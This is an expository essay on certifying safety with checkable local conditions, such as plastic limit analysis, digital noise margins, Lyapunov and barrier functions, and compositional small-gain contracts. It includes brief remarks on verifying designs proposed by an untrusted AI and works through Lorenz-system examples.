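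In the temperature example, the designer has to be right that the walls will stay between 0 and 100 degrees, but does not need to predict the weather. If a fire heats a wall to 300 degrees, the certificate no longer applies. Allowing for walls of up to 1,000 degrees would make the assumption safer, but the device would then have to withstand them. For a device that operates in the open atmosphere, the designer would need similar limits on everything that air, water, living things and people might do to it, and on everything it might do to them.

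## Point-by-point certificates for structures and digital circuits

Structural engineers often certify buildings whose internal forces they cannot calculate. Heyman (2018), in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, illustrates the problem with a four-legged table. Under a known weight, the table has unknown forces in four legs but only three equations of balance, which are not enough to determine them. A computer can find the forces by assuming that all four legs touch a rigid floor. But if one leg is a fraction of a millimetre off the ground, it carries nothing, and nobody knows in advance which leg that will be. Steel frames and cathedrals have the same problem because their foundations settle by small, unknown amounts.

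Engineers get around this with the safe theorem of plastic limit analysis. If an engineer can find a set of internal forces that balances the load at every point and nowhere exceeds the material's strength, the structure will not collapse under that load, even if the real forces are quite different. In the autobiography *Skeletons*, Heyman summarizes this as "If a structure can stand, then it will". The forces the engineer found are a certificate that can be checked one point at a time.

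In *Extended limit design theorems for continuous media*, Drucker, Prager and Greenberg (1952) extended earlier results of this kind to any perfectly plastic material (one that yields at a constant stress without breaking) and any history of loading. The engineer therefore does not need to know the order of the loads.

### A beam with fixed ends

A steel beam of span L has both ends fixed in rigid walls and carries a uniform load q per metre. The bending moment at a cross-section is the turning effect that one side of the beam exerts on the other. The largest moment the section can resist is its plastic moment, M. When the bending moment reaches M, the steel yields and the section turns like a hinge that still resists with moment M.

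The certificate lists the bending moment at five points, each L/4 from the next. Moments that make the beam sag are positive, and moments that bend it the other way are negative. At each of the three inner points, the checker doubles the moment, subtracts the moments at the two neighbouring points, and confirms that the result is q(L/4)². This is the condition for the forces to balance around that point. She also confirms that no moment exceeds M in either direction. Here are three valid certificates, with moments in multiples of M:

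| Certified load | Left end | ¼ of span | Middle | ¾ of span | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M/L² | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 12M/L² | −1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −1 |
| 16M/L² | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

At the middle of the last row, for example, 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which matches 16/16. (Five points are enough because the moment in all three cases is largest at the middle or the ends.)

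The first certificate treats the beam as if it merely rested on its supports. The second gives the moments that elastic theory predicts when the ends first yield, as Welleman shows in *Limit Analysis* (2021). If the load increases further, the ends keep resisting with moment M while the middle takes the rest, until the load reaches 16M/L², which is the load the third certificate allows. Another of Welleman's examples uses a standard steel section with a plastic moment of 216 kilonewton-metres. Over a span of eight metres, the three certificates would allow loads of 27, 40.5 and 54 kilonewtons per metre.

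No certificate can prove a higher load safe. Suppose the beam forms hinges at both ends and in the middle, and each half turns through a small angle θ. The end hinges absorb Mθ each and the middle one absorbs 2Mθ, which makes 4Mθ in total. The load qL falls by an average of θL/4, releasing qL²θ/4. If q exceeds 16M/L², the load releases more energy than the hinges can absorb, so the beam collapses. This calculation sets an upper limit on the load, just as the marked nodes showed that no other arrangement could produce more pairs.

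A similar energy calculation proves the safe theorem. Because the certificate's moments balance the load, the energy the load would release in any collapse is the sum, over the hinges, of the certificate's moment times the hinge's rotation. The hinges would absorb M times the sum of their rotations. If the certificate's moments are all below M, the load would release less energy than the hinges would absorb, so it cannot turn them. The proof does not use the real moments in the beam before collapse.

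A computer can also search for good designs this way. Prager (1957), in *Linear Programming and Structural Design*, reduced the economical design of ductile structures to linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a list of linear conditions. He warned that even simple structures could lead to large linear programs.

### Thrust lines in masonry arches

Heyman adapted the safe theorem to stone, which resists compression well but tension badly. In an arch, each block presses on the next, and the pressure at each joint acts as if concentrated at one point. The line of thrust connects these points. If an engineer can draw a line of thrust that balances the weight of every block and stays inside the masonry, the arch is safe under Heyman's assumptions. A hanging chain turned upside down gives such a line, although Nanayakkara, Liew and Gilbert note in *Thrust layouts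 in masonry gravity structures* that this method proved problematic in some cases.

In the eighteenth century Couplet found that a semicircular arch carrying only its own weight must be slightly thicker than 10 percent of its radius to contain a line of thrust. Heyman says that an arch with twice this minimum thickness has a "geometrical factor of safety" of 2. Engineers can also calculate the smallest and largest thrusts that an arch can exert on its supports. This helps a cathedral's surveyor decide how strong the temporary props must be when masons rebuild a flying buttress.

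### Where the safe theorem fails

The material has to be ductile, able to yield without breaking, so Heyman excludes cast iron and glass. Suppose the fixed beam were made of a glass that snapped at moment M. At a load of 12M/L², the ends would reach M and break. The beam would then rest on its supports, and balancing the load would require a moment of 1.5M in the middle, so it would break there too. Yet the third certificate allows a load of 16M/L².

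The structure also has to keep nearly its original shape. GlobalSpec's *Structural and Stress Analysis, Second Edition* limits the theorems to displacements too small to affect the way the loads act. A flat roof can break this condition in heavy rain. As it sags, water collects in the dip and its weight makes the roof sag further, an effect an engineer would miss by checking only the original load.

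A change of shape can also cause collapse through buckling. Pushing on the ends of a plastic ruler can make it bow sideways with a force far too small to crush it. The forces calculated for a straight ruler would pass every check. Buckling depends on the whole length, since doubling the length of a slender column cuts its buckling load to a quarter without changing the strength of each cross-section. Engineers therefore need a separate elastic analysis for stability, as *Establishment of plastic design in the UK* (2009) points out. However, *The obstacle problem in masonry structures and cable nets* (2022) reports that changes of shape have a negligible effect on the collapse load of a circular arch if it is thick enough for its radius.

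A small change in the local checks can also invalidate the theorem. Heyman assumed that stone could not resist tension anywhere. Some later engineers applied this only to the joints, which is more realistic, and assumed that the theorem still held. Bagi gives counterexamples in *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails*. In one, a rigid figure of a boy sits on a bench with a backpack so heavy that their combined weight acts outside the part of the bench that supports him from below. He falls over, even though pressure and friction between him and the bench can balance the weight in the calculation. Bagi warns that a computer program based on the theorem would report a complicated structure as stable even if it contained a similar arrangement.

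Bagi proves narrower versions of the theorem for rigid, unbreakable blocks. If the balancing forces include friction, the certificate covers only collapses in which no two blocks shift along their joint. Without friction, it covers every collapse. Both versions also require that every possible movement they cover opens at least one of the contacts where the balancing forces act. This excludes a pyramid standing on its tip, which is balanced but topples at the slightest tilt.

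### Noise margins

In a long chain of electronic parts, small errors can accumulate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* considers a picture stored as voltages, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and intermediate values for grey. The signal passes through blocks that copy or invert it, each adding a small error. The next block cannot correct the error because the altered voltage is also a valid shade of grey. If every block added 0.01 volts, a hundred blocks could turn black into white.

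Digital circuits avoid this by using only two values, 0 and 1, with stricter limits on what a gate may send than on what it must accept. (A gate is a small circuit that computes a simple function, such as AND or NOT.) In MIT OpenCourseWare's worked example, the limits are:

| Value | A gate must send | A gate must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 volts or less | 1 volt or less |
| 1 | 3.5 volts or more | 3 volts or more |

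The difference of 0.5 volts is the noise margin. If a gate sends a 0 at 0.5 volts and the wire picks up 0.4 volts of noise, the next gate receives 0.9 volts. It still reads a 0, and its own output is within the strict limits again.

This local rule makes circuits of any size work correctly. Suppose every gate obeys the limits, noise stays within the margin, each input comes from one other gate or from outside, and the wiring contains no loops. We can then list the gates so that each comes after all the gates that feed it. If any gates gave wrong outputs, one of them would come first on the list. Its inputs would be correct and within the limits, since the earlier gates worked and the noise was small enough. But a gate that obeys the limits gives the right output for such inputs, so no gate gives a wrong output. The argument is like the one for the loop that summed an array, with gates in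 place of visits to line 2. Designers can also find the circuit's maximum delay by adding the gates' delays along the slowest path.

The voltage limits require a gate to amplify. As an inverter's input rises from 1 to 3 volts, its output has to fall from at least 3.5 volts to at most 0.5, so a 2-volt change in the input has to change the output by at least 3 volts. Engineers cannot achieve this with resistors, capacitors and inductors alone, so they need nonlinear devices such as transistors.

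### Design rules and equivalence checking

The factory also has to be able to make the circuit. A chip's layout is a set of shapes for each layer of metal, silicon and other materials, and the factory publishes design rules for these shapes. For example, a rule might require wires to be at least 40 nanometres wide and 40 nanometres apart. A program can check most rules by examining each shape and the shapes near it. If the layout passes, the factory can probably make it without broken wires or short circuits, but the circuit may still compute the wrong thing. Another program therefore works out the connections from the layout and compares them with the intended circuit.

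That intended circuit has usually changed many times, because designers use software to turn a written description into gates and then rearrange the gates for speed. An equivalence checker confirms that the new version computes the same outputs as the old one. For a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, trying every input would take 2^128 tests, or about 3 × 10^38. The checker pairs up the registers (memory cells) in the two versions and, for each block of logic between registers, looks for a proof that no input makes the versions differ. If every block passes and the paired registers start with the same contents, each pair will match after every clock tick.

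Here the specification is the older version of the circuit, so if that version contains a mistake, the checker will accept a new version with the same mistake.

### Crosstalk, supply droop and metastability

Two wires with no connection in the circuit diagram may run side by side on the chip. When one switches, its electric field changes the voltage on the other, an effect called crosstalk. Suppose the first wire swings by 3 volts, and a fifth of the second wire's capacitance (its capacity to store charge) is shared with the first. The second wire's voltage can then shift by up to 0.6 volts, which is more than the 0.5-volt margin. A checker that uses only the circuit diagram will miss this, much as the network nodes missed a second root when they failed to detect some of their links, so engineers also have to check the layout for crosstalk.

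Gates also share a power supply. UMBC's *Digital Abstraction and Noise* lists supply current and fast switching among the sources of noise. When many gates switch at once, the supply voltage droops for all of them. A current of 50 amps through a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts, and a sudden change in current lowers it further. Nobody can tell how large the droop will be by examining one gate. Engineers can estimate the worst case for the whole chip and require every gate to tolerate it. They can then check the gates separately again, provided the estimate is right.

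Metastability is harder to remove because it comes from the registers. A register stores a bit using a feedback loop, so the argument for circuits without loops does not apply inside it. If a signal from outside changes just as the register reads it, the register's voltage may stay between the levels for 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. MIT OpenCourseWare's limits do not require gates to interpret such a voltage consistently, so one gate may read it as 0 while another reads it as 1.

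Designers deal with this by waiting, often by passing the signal through a second register. The chance that a register is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 picoseconds, waiting one nanosecond reduces it by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. Soundness is then probabilistic, as it is for PCPs, but the probability depends on physical measurements instead of the verifier's random choices.

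### The cost of staying inside the theory

Engineers rarely know exactly how strong their materials are or how large the load will be, so they leave a margin. Suppose an engineer certifies the fixed beam for 16M/L² but allows only 12M/L² in use. If the steel turns out 10 percent weaker than she assumed, the beam can still carry 14.4M/L², which is just enough for a load 20 percent heavier than planned. She does not need to know which sections are weak. Without the margin, one weak section in the wrong place could make the beam collapse.

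Choosing a margin requires knowing how much the parts vary, which is easier with standard parts. Steel mills make sections in catalogued sizes and grades, and chip designers use libraries of gates whose voltages and delays engineers have already measured. An AI's operators could require it to build only from such parts. But if its design exploited some regularity of nature that people had not discovered, as Yudkowsky expects of a pivotal act, they could not use a catalogue to choose the margin.

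Designers also give up performance. A wire with four distinguishable voltages could carry two bits at a time, but digital designers use it for one. They set the clock for the slowest path under the worst expected conditions, even though most signals arrive earlier. Many chips that pass these checks still fail when first made.

A designer has to accept these drawbacks deliberately. A search that rewards only performance may find a design that depends on effects the theory leaves out. For example, an evolutionary search produced a working circuit that did not follow the digital abstraction.

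## Certificates for systems that change over time

Unlike a loaded beam, a moving machine passes through a series of states. A state is the list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that determines what the system does next. To certify such a machine, engineers look for an invariant, like the temperature range that the row of cells could not leave. For systems that change continuously, they usually build the invariant from a Lyapunov function or a barrier function.

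Let the law of motion be x′ = f(x), where x is the state and x′ is its rate of change. Any smooth function V of the state then changes at the rate V′ = ∇V · f(x). This is the slope of V along each coordinate times the rate at which that coordinate changes, summed over all coordinates. The formula uses only the present state, so a checker can compute V′ without knowing the system's past or future states.

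A Lyapunov function shows that a system which starts close enough to a resting state, labelled 0, stays close to it. It has to meet these conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V′(x) ≤ 0 at every state. (If V′(x) < 0 everywhere except at 0, the system also settles down to 0.)

A barrier function shows that a system never enters an unsafe state. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use these conditions:

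- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the system may start.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′(x) > 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Suppose some trajectory (the path of the state through time) led from a permitted start to an unsafe state. B would end up negative, so there would be a last moment when it was 0. B could not be rising at that moment, because it would be negative immediately afterwards. But the last condition requires it to be rising, so no such trajectory exists. This argument covers infinitely many trajectories without computing any of them, even for chaotic systems.

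The strict inequality matters. Take a point that moves left at constant speed, x′ = −1, and let B = x³. At x = 0 the rate of change is B′ = 3x² × (−1) = 0, so a checker who required only B′ ≥ 0 would accept B, even though the point moves through 0 into the unsafe states where x < 0.

### A damped oscillator

A weight on a spring with friction obeys x′ = v and v′ = −x − v, in suitable units, where x is its position and v its velocity. The spring contributes −x and the friction −v. The energy is E = (x² + v²)/2, and its rate of change is

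E′ = xx′ + vv′ = xv + v(−x − v) = −v².

This is never positive, so the energy never rises. If the weight starts at x = 3 with v = 4, its energy is 12.5. Since x² can never exceed 2E, the position stays between −5 and 5 forever. (Solving the equations shows that the weight actually gets no further than about 4.3.)

Now suppose an unknown, changing force w pushes the weight with a strength of at most d in either direction. The energy then changes at the rate −v² + vw, which is positive when the weight moves slowly in the direction of the push. The energy could rise by up to d²/4 per unit of time, so the bound on position widens over time.

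A different function still works. Let V = x² + xv + v². Without the force, V′ = −V. With it,

V′ = −V + (x + 2v)w.

Because (x + 2v)² = 4V − 3x², the last term is at most 2d√V, so V falls whenever it is above 4d². Also, V = ¾x² + (x/2 + v)², so x² is at most 4V/3.

If d = 1 and the weight starts as before, V starts at 37 and never exceeds it, so the position stays within about 7.0 of the centre. V then falls towards 4 or below, so in the long run the position stays within about 2.3. Without the force, the position was guaranteed to stay within 5, and the weight eventually came to rest. In general, the long-run range is about 2.3d. The worst possible force can move a weight that starts from rest only about 1.4d, so the certificate overestimates the range. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, 2026) derives a similar bound for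 an oscillator with twice the friction. In that bound, the effect of the starting state fades exponentially, and the effect of the force depends only on its strongest push towards the unsafe side.

### Sums of squares

These inequalities must hold at infinitely many states, so a checker cannot test them one by one. If the functions are polynomials, she can use sums of squares instead, because a sum of squares is never negative. For example, she can multiply out ¾x² + (x/2 + v)² to confirm that it equals V, which shows that V is never negative.

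*Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) explains that a computer finds the squares by searching for a matrix G with no negative eigenvalues such that the polynomial equals mᵀGm, where m lists all products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree. Standard methods solve this problem to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time, whereas deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard in general.

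The method misses some valid certificates. The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is not a sum of squares, but it is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least x²y², the cube root of their product. The matrix also grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree six, the matrix has 10 rows with two variables, 286 with ten, and 176,851 with a hundred.

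Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. In this system, y decays to zero regardless of x, and once y is below 1, x shrinks too. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² certifies that the system is stable, but a search restricted to polynomials would never find it.

### Searching for a counterexample

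Satisfiability solvers can handle a wider range of functions. The checker uses the solver to search for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere. If it finds one, the designer can use it to correct the certificate. The solver may also run out of time, or report only that a slightly weakened version of the question has an answer. Neither result shows whether the condition holds.

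Cao and colleagues combine such solvers with Lean and a language model that proposes certificates. In one of their examples, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model proposed a rule for steering the system and the certificate B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers confirmed that the steering stayed within its limits, that the starting states lay inside the circle and that the unsafe disc lay outside it. The remaining condition was that B rises everywhere on the circle. This condition contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then proved in Lean, on its third attempt, that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

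The system certified 81 of 105 test problems (77 percent), compared with about 60 percent when the model had one attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, the solvers alone could not finish the check. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) also uses a language model to propose barrier functions. Holding the proposed function fixed turns a hard search into a convex problem, and Ren and Zhao report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods.

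### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can serve as the function V or B. Engineers usually train it to meet the conditions at sampled states and then verify it everywhere else. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this approach and offers a way to train on whole sets of states, so that the certificate is valid as soon as training converges.

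Yarbrough and colleagues use networks that divide the space of states into flat-sided regions and are linear, up to a constant, within each region. If a network's output is positive at every corner of a region, it is positive throughout. They separately check, using the exact equations of motion, that the output falls along every trajectory. In one example, a network with eight neurons created 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The verifier returns a bad state from each failing region, and training continues with these states added until no failures remain.

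They also prove that verifying such a network is co-NP-complete. One bad state is enough to refute a candidate, but no known method can confirm every good candidate in polynomial time. This complicates the common argument that certificates are far easier to check than to find. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. The argument holds when the certificate comes with its squares written out, but a neural network supplied without a proof leaves much of the checking to the verifier. The verifier could require an untrusted AI to supply a detailed proof as well.

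Run times vary widely. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) replace the network and the equations of motion with simpler upper and lower bounds, and split any region where the bounds are too loose to decide. One check took 1.7 seconds, while the solver dReal needed more than ten minutes for the same network. The hardest check took 36 minutes and involved three million regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports times for a robot arm and for a drone flying in a vertical plane. The usual model of such a drone has six state variables (two coordinates, the tilt, and their rates of change), according to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025).

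In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) certify a controller for a drone that moves in three dimensions and has ten state variables. They certify contraction, meaning that any two trajectories get closer together at an exponential rate as long as they and the shortest path between them stay inside a given region. A theorem about matrices lets them check this by examining 1,024 extreme cases, whereas an obvious method would require more than 10³⁰.

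| System | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six test problems (Vertovec and colleagues) | Verify a neural barrier function | 2 seconds to 36 minutes |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Verify that a neural Lyapunov function falls | 5 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor, 1 to 2 hours without |
| Robot arm | The same | 5 to 9.5 hours on a graphics processor, over 12 hours without |
| Drone with ten state variables | Train a controller and certify contraction | Under 10 minutes, after compilation |

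These tasks are too different for a fair comparison of methods, but they give an idea of the scale. Of the 80 distinct systems that Cao and colleagues collected from earlier work, only seven had five or more state variables.

Even these small systems are sometimes simplified. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network replaces a drone's equations of motion. A certificate then covers the network, but it applies to the real drone only as far as the network matches the drone's motion.

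One alternative is to postpone part of the check until the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the system and verifies the certificate only for states the system could soon reach. This takes much less computation, but the monitor may find a problem when it is too late to stop.

### Contracts between parts

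Engineers usually certify a large network by certifying its parts and then checking how they fit together. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls certifying the whole network at once intractable for systems such as power grids, because they have too many state variables.

Assume-guarantee contracts are one way to do this. Each part has a guarantee about its output that holds as long as its input meets some assumption. If every part's guarantee implies the assumptions of the parts it feeds, the checker can ignore what happens inside the parts.

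Loops need care, because each part's guarantee may depend on the other's. For example, suppose two devices each copy the other's output at the same instant. Each is guaranteed to output 0 if its input is 0, but both could output 1 forever without violating that guarantee. If each device copies with a delay of one step and both start at 0, the guarantees do prove that both always output 0, because if both output 0 at one step, both output 0 at the next.

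Parts that are stable alone can also be unstable together. Suppose machines A and B share a room, and let x and y be the number of degrees by which they are too hot. Each gives off more heat as it warms, so that

x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y + 0.6x.

Each machine returns to its normal temperature if its neighbour is at normal, so testing each machine separately would find nothing wrong. But if both machines are running and A starts one degree too hot, A is about 59 degrees too hot after 50 units of time.

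Checking the interface catches this. Suppose A's guarantee is to stay within X degrees of normal if B stays within Y, and B's is to stay within Y if A stays within X. A's guarantee holds only if X is at least 2Y, and B's only if Y is at least 0.6X. X would then have to be at least 1.2X, which is impossible for any positive X.

If B's coefficient is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the contracts fit with X = 2 and Y = 0.9. When x reaches 2, its rate of change is at most −2 + 1.8, so it must fall. When y reaches 0.9, its rate is at most −0.9 + 0.8, so it must also fall. Similarly, each temperature must rise when it reaches its lower limit, so the temperatures can never leave these ranges.

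### The small-gain condition

The coefficients 2 and 0.4 are gains, limits on how strongly one part responds to another. In this example, the loop is stable if the product of the gains is below one and unstable if it is above one. The small-gain condition requires this product to be below one. In general, the condition is sufficient for stability but not always necessary. If B's coefficient were −0.6, so that a hot A made B cooler, the loop would be stable, but a check based only on the sizes of the gains would reject it.

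Wang and colleagues extend the condition to safety in networks with many loops. A network of safe parts is not necessarily safe, so their theorem requires any violation of a safety limit to shrink as its effects travel round every loop in the network. This needs to hold only near the limits, which suits controllers that act only when something gets too close. They use the theorem to prove that a simple rule for moving robots is safe. Under this rule, each robot reacts to nearby robots and obstacles as if a compressed spring were pushing it away.

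Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a version that each part can check from its own state and its neighbours' states, much like the nodes of a network reading labels. Part i has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, and at each time step

Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum covers the part itself and its neighbours, dᵢ is the outside disturbance, and ψ limits its effect. The gains γᵢⱼ for each part must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. Now consider the largest Vᵢ anywhere in the network. At each step it shrinks to at most 1 − ε times its old value, plus the effect of the disturbance. In the long run it is therefore at most ψd/ε, where d is the largest disturbance, however many parts there are. If ε = 0.1 and ψ = 1, for example, disturbances of 0.01 produce a value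 of at most 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulations of up to 50 road vehicles, 20 drones and 50 power inverters. Training and verification for the 50 vehicles took 1,108 seconds, including 47 for verification. Without the shortcuts, the process reached a four-hour limit. Ten vehicles took just as long as 50 because many vehicles were identical and had identical surroundings, so checking one of each type was enough. A design with thousands of different parts would not benefit from this.

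The tests also show why it matters which property is certified. In a line of vehicles, a small change of speed at the front can grow as it passes down the line. A controller from an earlier method, which used stability certificates, still amplified a strong disturbance by a factor of up to 1.12 from one vehicle to the next. If this happened at every vehicle, the disturbance would be more than 200 times larger by the fiftieth. The new controller kept the factor at 0.993 because its certificate covers this growth.

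### What the checker must know about each coupling

According to the survey, these ways of combining certificates traditionally require precise knowledge of the network's dynamics. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) constructs local barrier functions from data and adds them up to get one for the whole system. The sum is valid only if the parts also satisfy a global condition that depends on how they are connected.

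The equations of motion do not always have to be known exactly. Zhou and colleagues learn them from samples and then require each Vᵢ to meet its condition with a margin large enough to cover the learning error. To calculate this margin, they still have to assume a limit on how sharply the true behaviour can change between samples. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) does not require a known model or a map of the connections, although it still treats the influence of other parts as inputs to each part. Methods that learn from data are harder to apply to a machine that nobody has built, because it cannot be measured yet.

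A small-gain certificate requires an upper limit for every coupling, valid in all the conditions the system may meet. A machine with a thousand parts has 999,000 ordered pairs. The designer will set the limit at zero for most of them, but a limit of zero is also a claim about the machine and needs evidence. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the two machines pass the check with a product of 0.8. But if A also warmed B through a pipe that the designer had left out, adding 0.15 to the gain of 0.4, the product would rise to 1.1 and both machines would overheat.

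## Chaos and what can still be certified

The certificate for the drone with ten state variables showed that its trajectories get closer together. In a chaotic system, trajectories that start almost together usually separate until they have little in common. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The standard example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 published a greatly simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

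x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x describes how fast the fluid turns over, and y and z describe how its temperature varies. A typical trajectory loops around one point for a while, then around another, and keeps switching between them without settling into a repeating pattern.

### The forecast horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. A small starting error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t. If a forecast stops being useful once the error reaches Δ, it lasts until δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

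T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For Lorenz's system, *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* gives λ as 0.906, so errors become about 2.5 times larger in each unit of time. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches 1, the horizons are:

| Starting error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 | 15.3 |
| 0.000000000001 | 30.5 |

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely always extends the horizon by (ln 10)/0.906, or about 2.5 units of time. A trajectory makes only three or four loops in that time. Extending the horizon from 15.3 to 30.5 requires measuring the starting state a million times more precisely.

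A computer can still follow the equations for a long time if it keeps enough digits. *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014) describes a calculation of one trajectory up to time 1,000. A second calculation with 800-digit numbers confirmed it. By the formula, a forecast that long requires knowing the starting state to about 393 digits. No instrument can measure anything to even 50 digits, so nobody could make such a forecast for a real fluid.

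The formula uses an average rate of error growth, but the actual rate depends on the starting state. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows that errors in Lorenz's system hardly grow from some states but quickly ruin the forecast from others.

### Lorenz's 1969 argument

According to the formula, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they measure precisely enough. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that some fluids may instead have a fixed forecast horizon, however small the starting error. These are fluids such as the atmosphere, where large weather systems contain clouds and clouds contain small eddies.

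Palmer illustrates the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 kilometres wide. Suppose that, with perfect observations, it can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. The forecast eventually fails because the model ignores everything smaller than a box. If we halve the width of the boxes, the errors start at a smaller scale, but errors at that scale also grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, they take only 3.5 days to reach the old box size, and the horizon becomes 10.5 days instead of 14. The next halving adds 1.75 days. If we continue forever, the horizon approaches

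7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

This argument depends on errors growing faster at smaller scales. If they grew equally fast at every scale, each halving would add another seven days and there would be no limit.

In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series would stop after about 23 halvings. This makes no practical difference, because by then the total is within a tenth of a second of 14 days.

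With the constants he chose, Lorenz estimated predictability horizons of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Lorenz (1975) later noted that the theory establishes that predictability decays, but not how fast. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model behind the 1969 estimates is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy that does not suit it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts of storms. Large-scale winds carry so much energy that a tiny relative error in them can degrade a forecast as much as a large relative error in the small eddies.

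Palmer notes that by 2024 nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have a fixed horizon. This question is related to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI claims to have solved, but it is not the same one.

### A region that trajectories cannot leave

A forecast gives the position of one trajectory at one time. Many safety claims require only that no trajectory ever enter a given region, and chaos does not prevent us from proving such claims.

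For Lorenz's system, let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Using the equations of motion, a checker can multiply out both sides to confirm that

V′ = 3080.5 − 2V − 18x² − (10/3)(z − 7.6)²,

where 3080.5 is a rounded figure. The last two terms are never positive, so V′ is at most 3080.5 − 2V. On the sphere of radius 40 around (0, 0, 38), V is 1,600, so V falls at a rate of at least 119.5. Every trajectory that reaches the sphere therefore crosses it inwards. Further out, V falls even faster, so every trajectory that starts outside the ball eventually enters it. The ball is a trapping region, a set that trajectories enter and then never leave.

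*Extinction of multiple populations and a team of Die-out Lyapunov functions* (2022) credits Lorenz with constructing the first function of this kind for his system. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024) used a computer to reduce the radius of the trapping ball to 39.25, from the 101.33 given by an earlier general theorem. The formula above gives the same radius, since V′ is negative whenever V is more than 1,540.3, or about 39.25².

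The certificate also tolerates disturbances. Suppose an unknown force pushes the state in any direction at a speed of up to 1. On the sphere of radius 40, this adds at most 80 to V′, so V′ stays negative. A push one thousandth as strong would ruin a forecast of the position within about eight units of time, but it could not push the state out of the ball.

### Long-run averages

Engineers can also certify averages. Along any trajectory, the average of V′ over a period of time is the total change in V divided by the length of that period. If the trajectory stays in a bounded region, V can change only by a limited amount, so the average approaches zero as the period grows. This holds for any smooth function V, and each choice of V gives a different equation about averages. Goluskin (2016) calls such functions auxiliary functions in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*.

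Three simple choices are enough to find the largest possible average of z in Lorenz's system:

1. For V = x²/2, V′ = 10xy − 10x². So x² and xy have the same average.
2. For V = z, V′ = xy − (8/3)z. So the average of xy is 8/3 times the average of z.
3. For V = (y² + z²)/2, V′ = 28xy − y² − (8/3)z². So the average of y² plus 8/3 times the average of z² equals 28 times the average of xy.

The average of (y − x)² cannot be negative, so by the first equation the average of y² is at least the average of xy. By the third equation, 8/3 times the average of z² is then at most 27 times the average of xy. By the second equation, the average of z² is therefore at most 27 times the average of z. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the average of z is at most 27.

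No smaller upper bound on the average of z is possible, because the system has two resting states with z = 27. In simulations, z averages about 23.5 on chaotic trajectories. The bound is higher because it covers every trajectory, including those that stay at rest.

For more complicated averages, a computer searches for V with the sum-of-squares method. For eleven averages, Goluskin certified bounds within one percent of the largest values found on any trajectory. Small rounding errors in the computer's solutions can make a false bound look valid, so he used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

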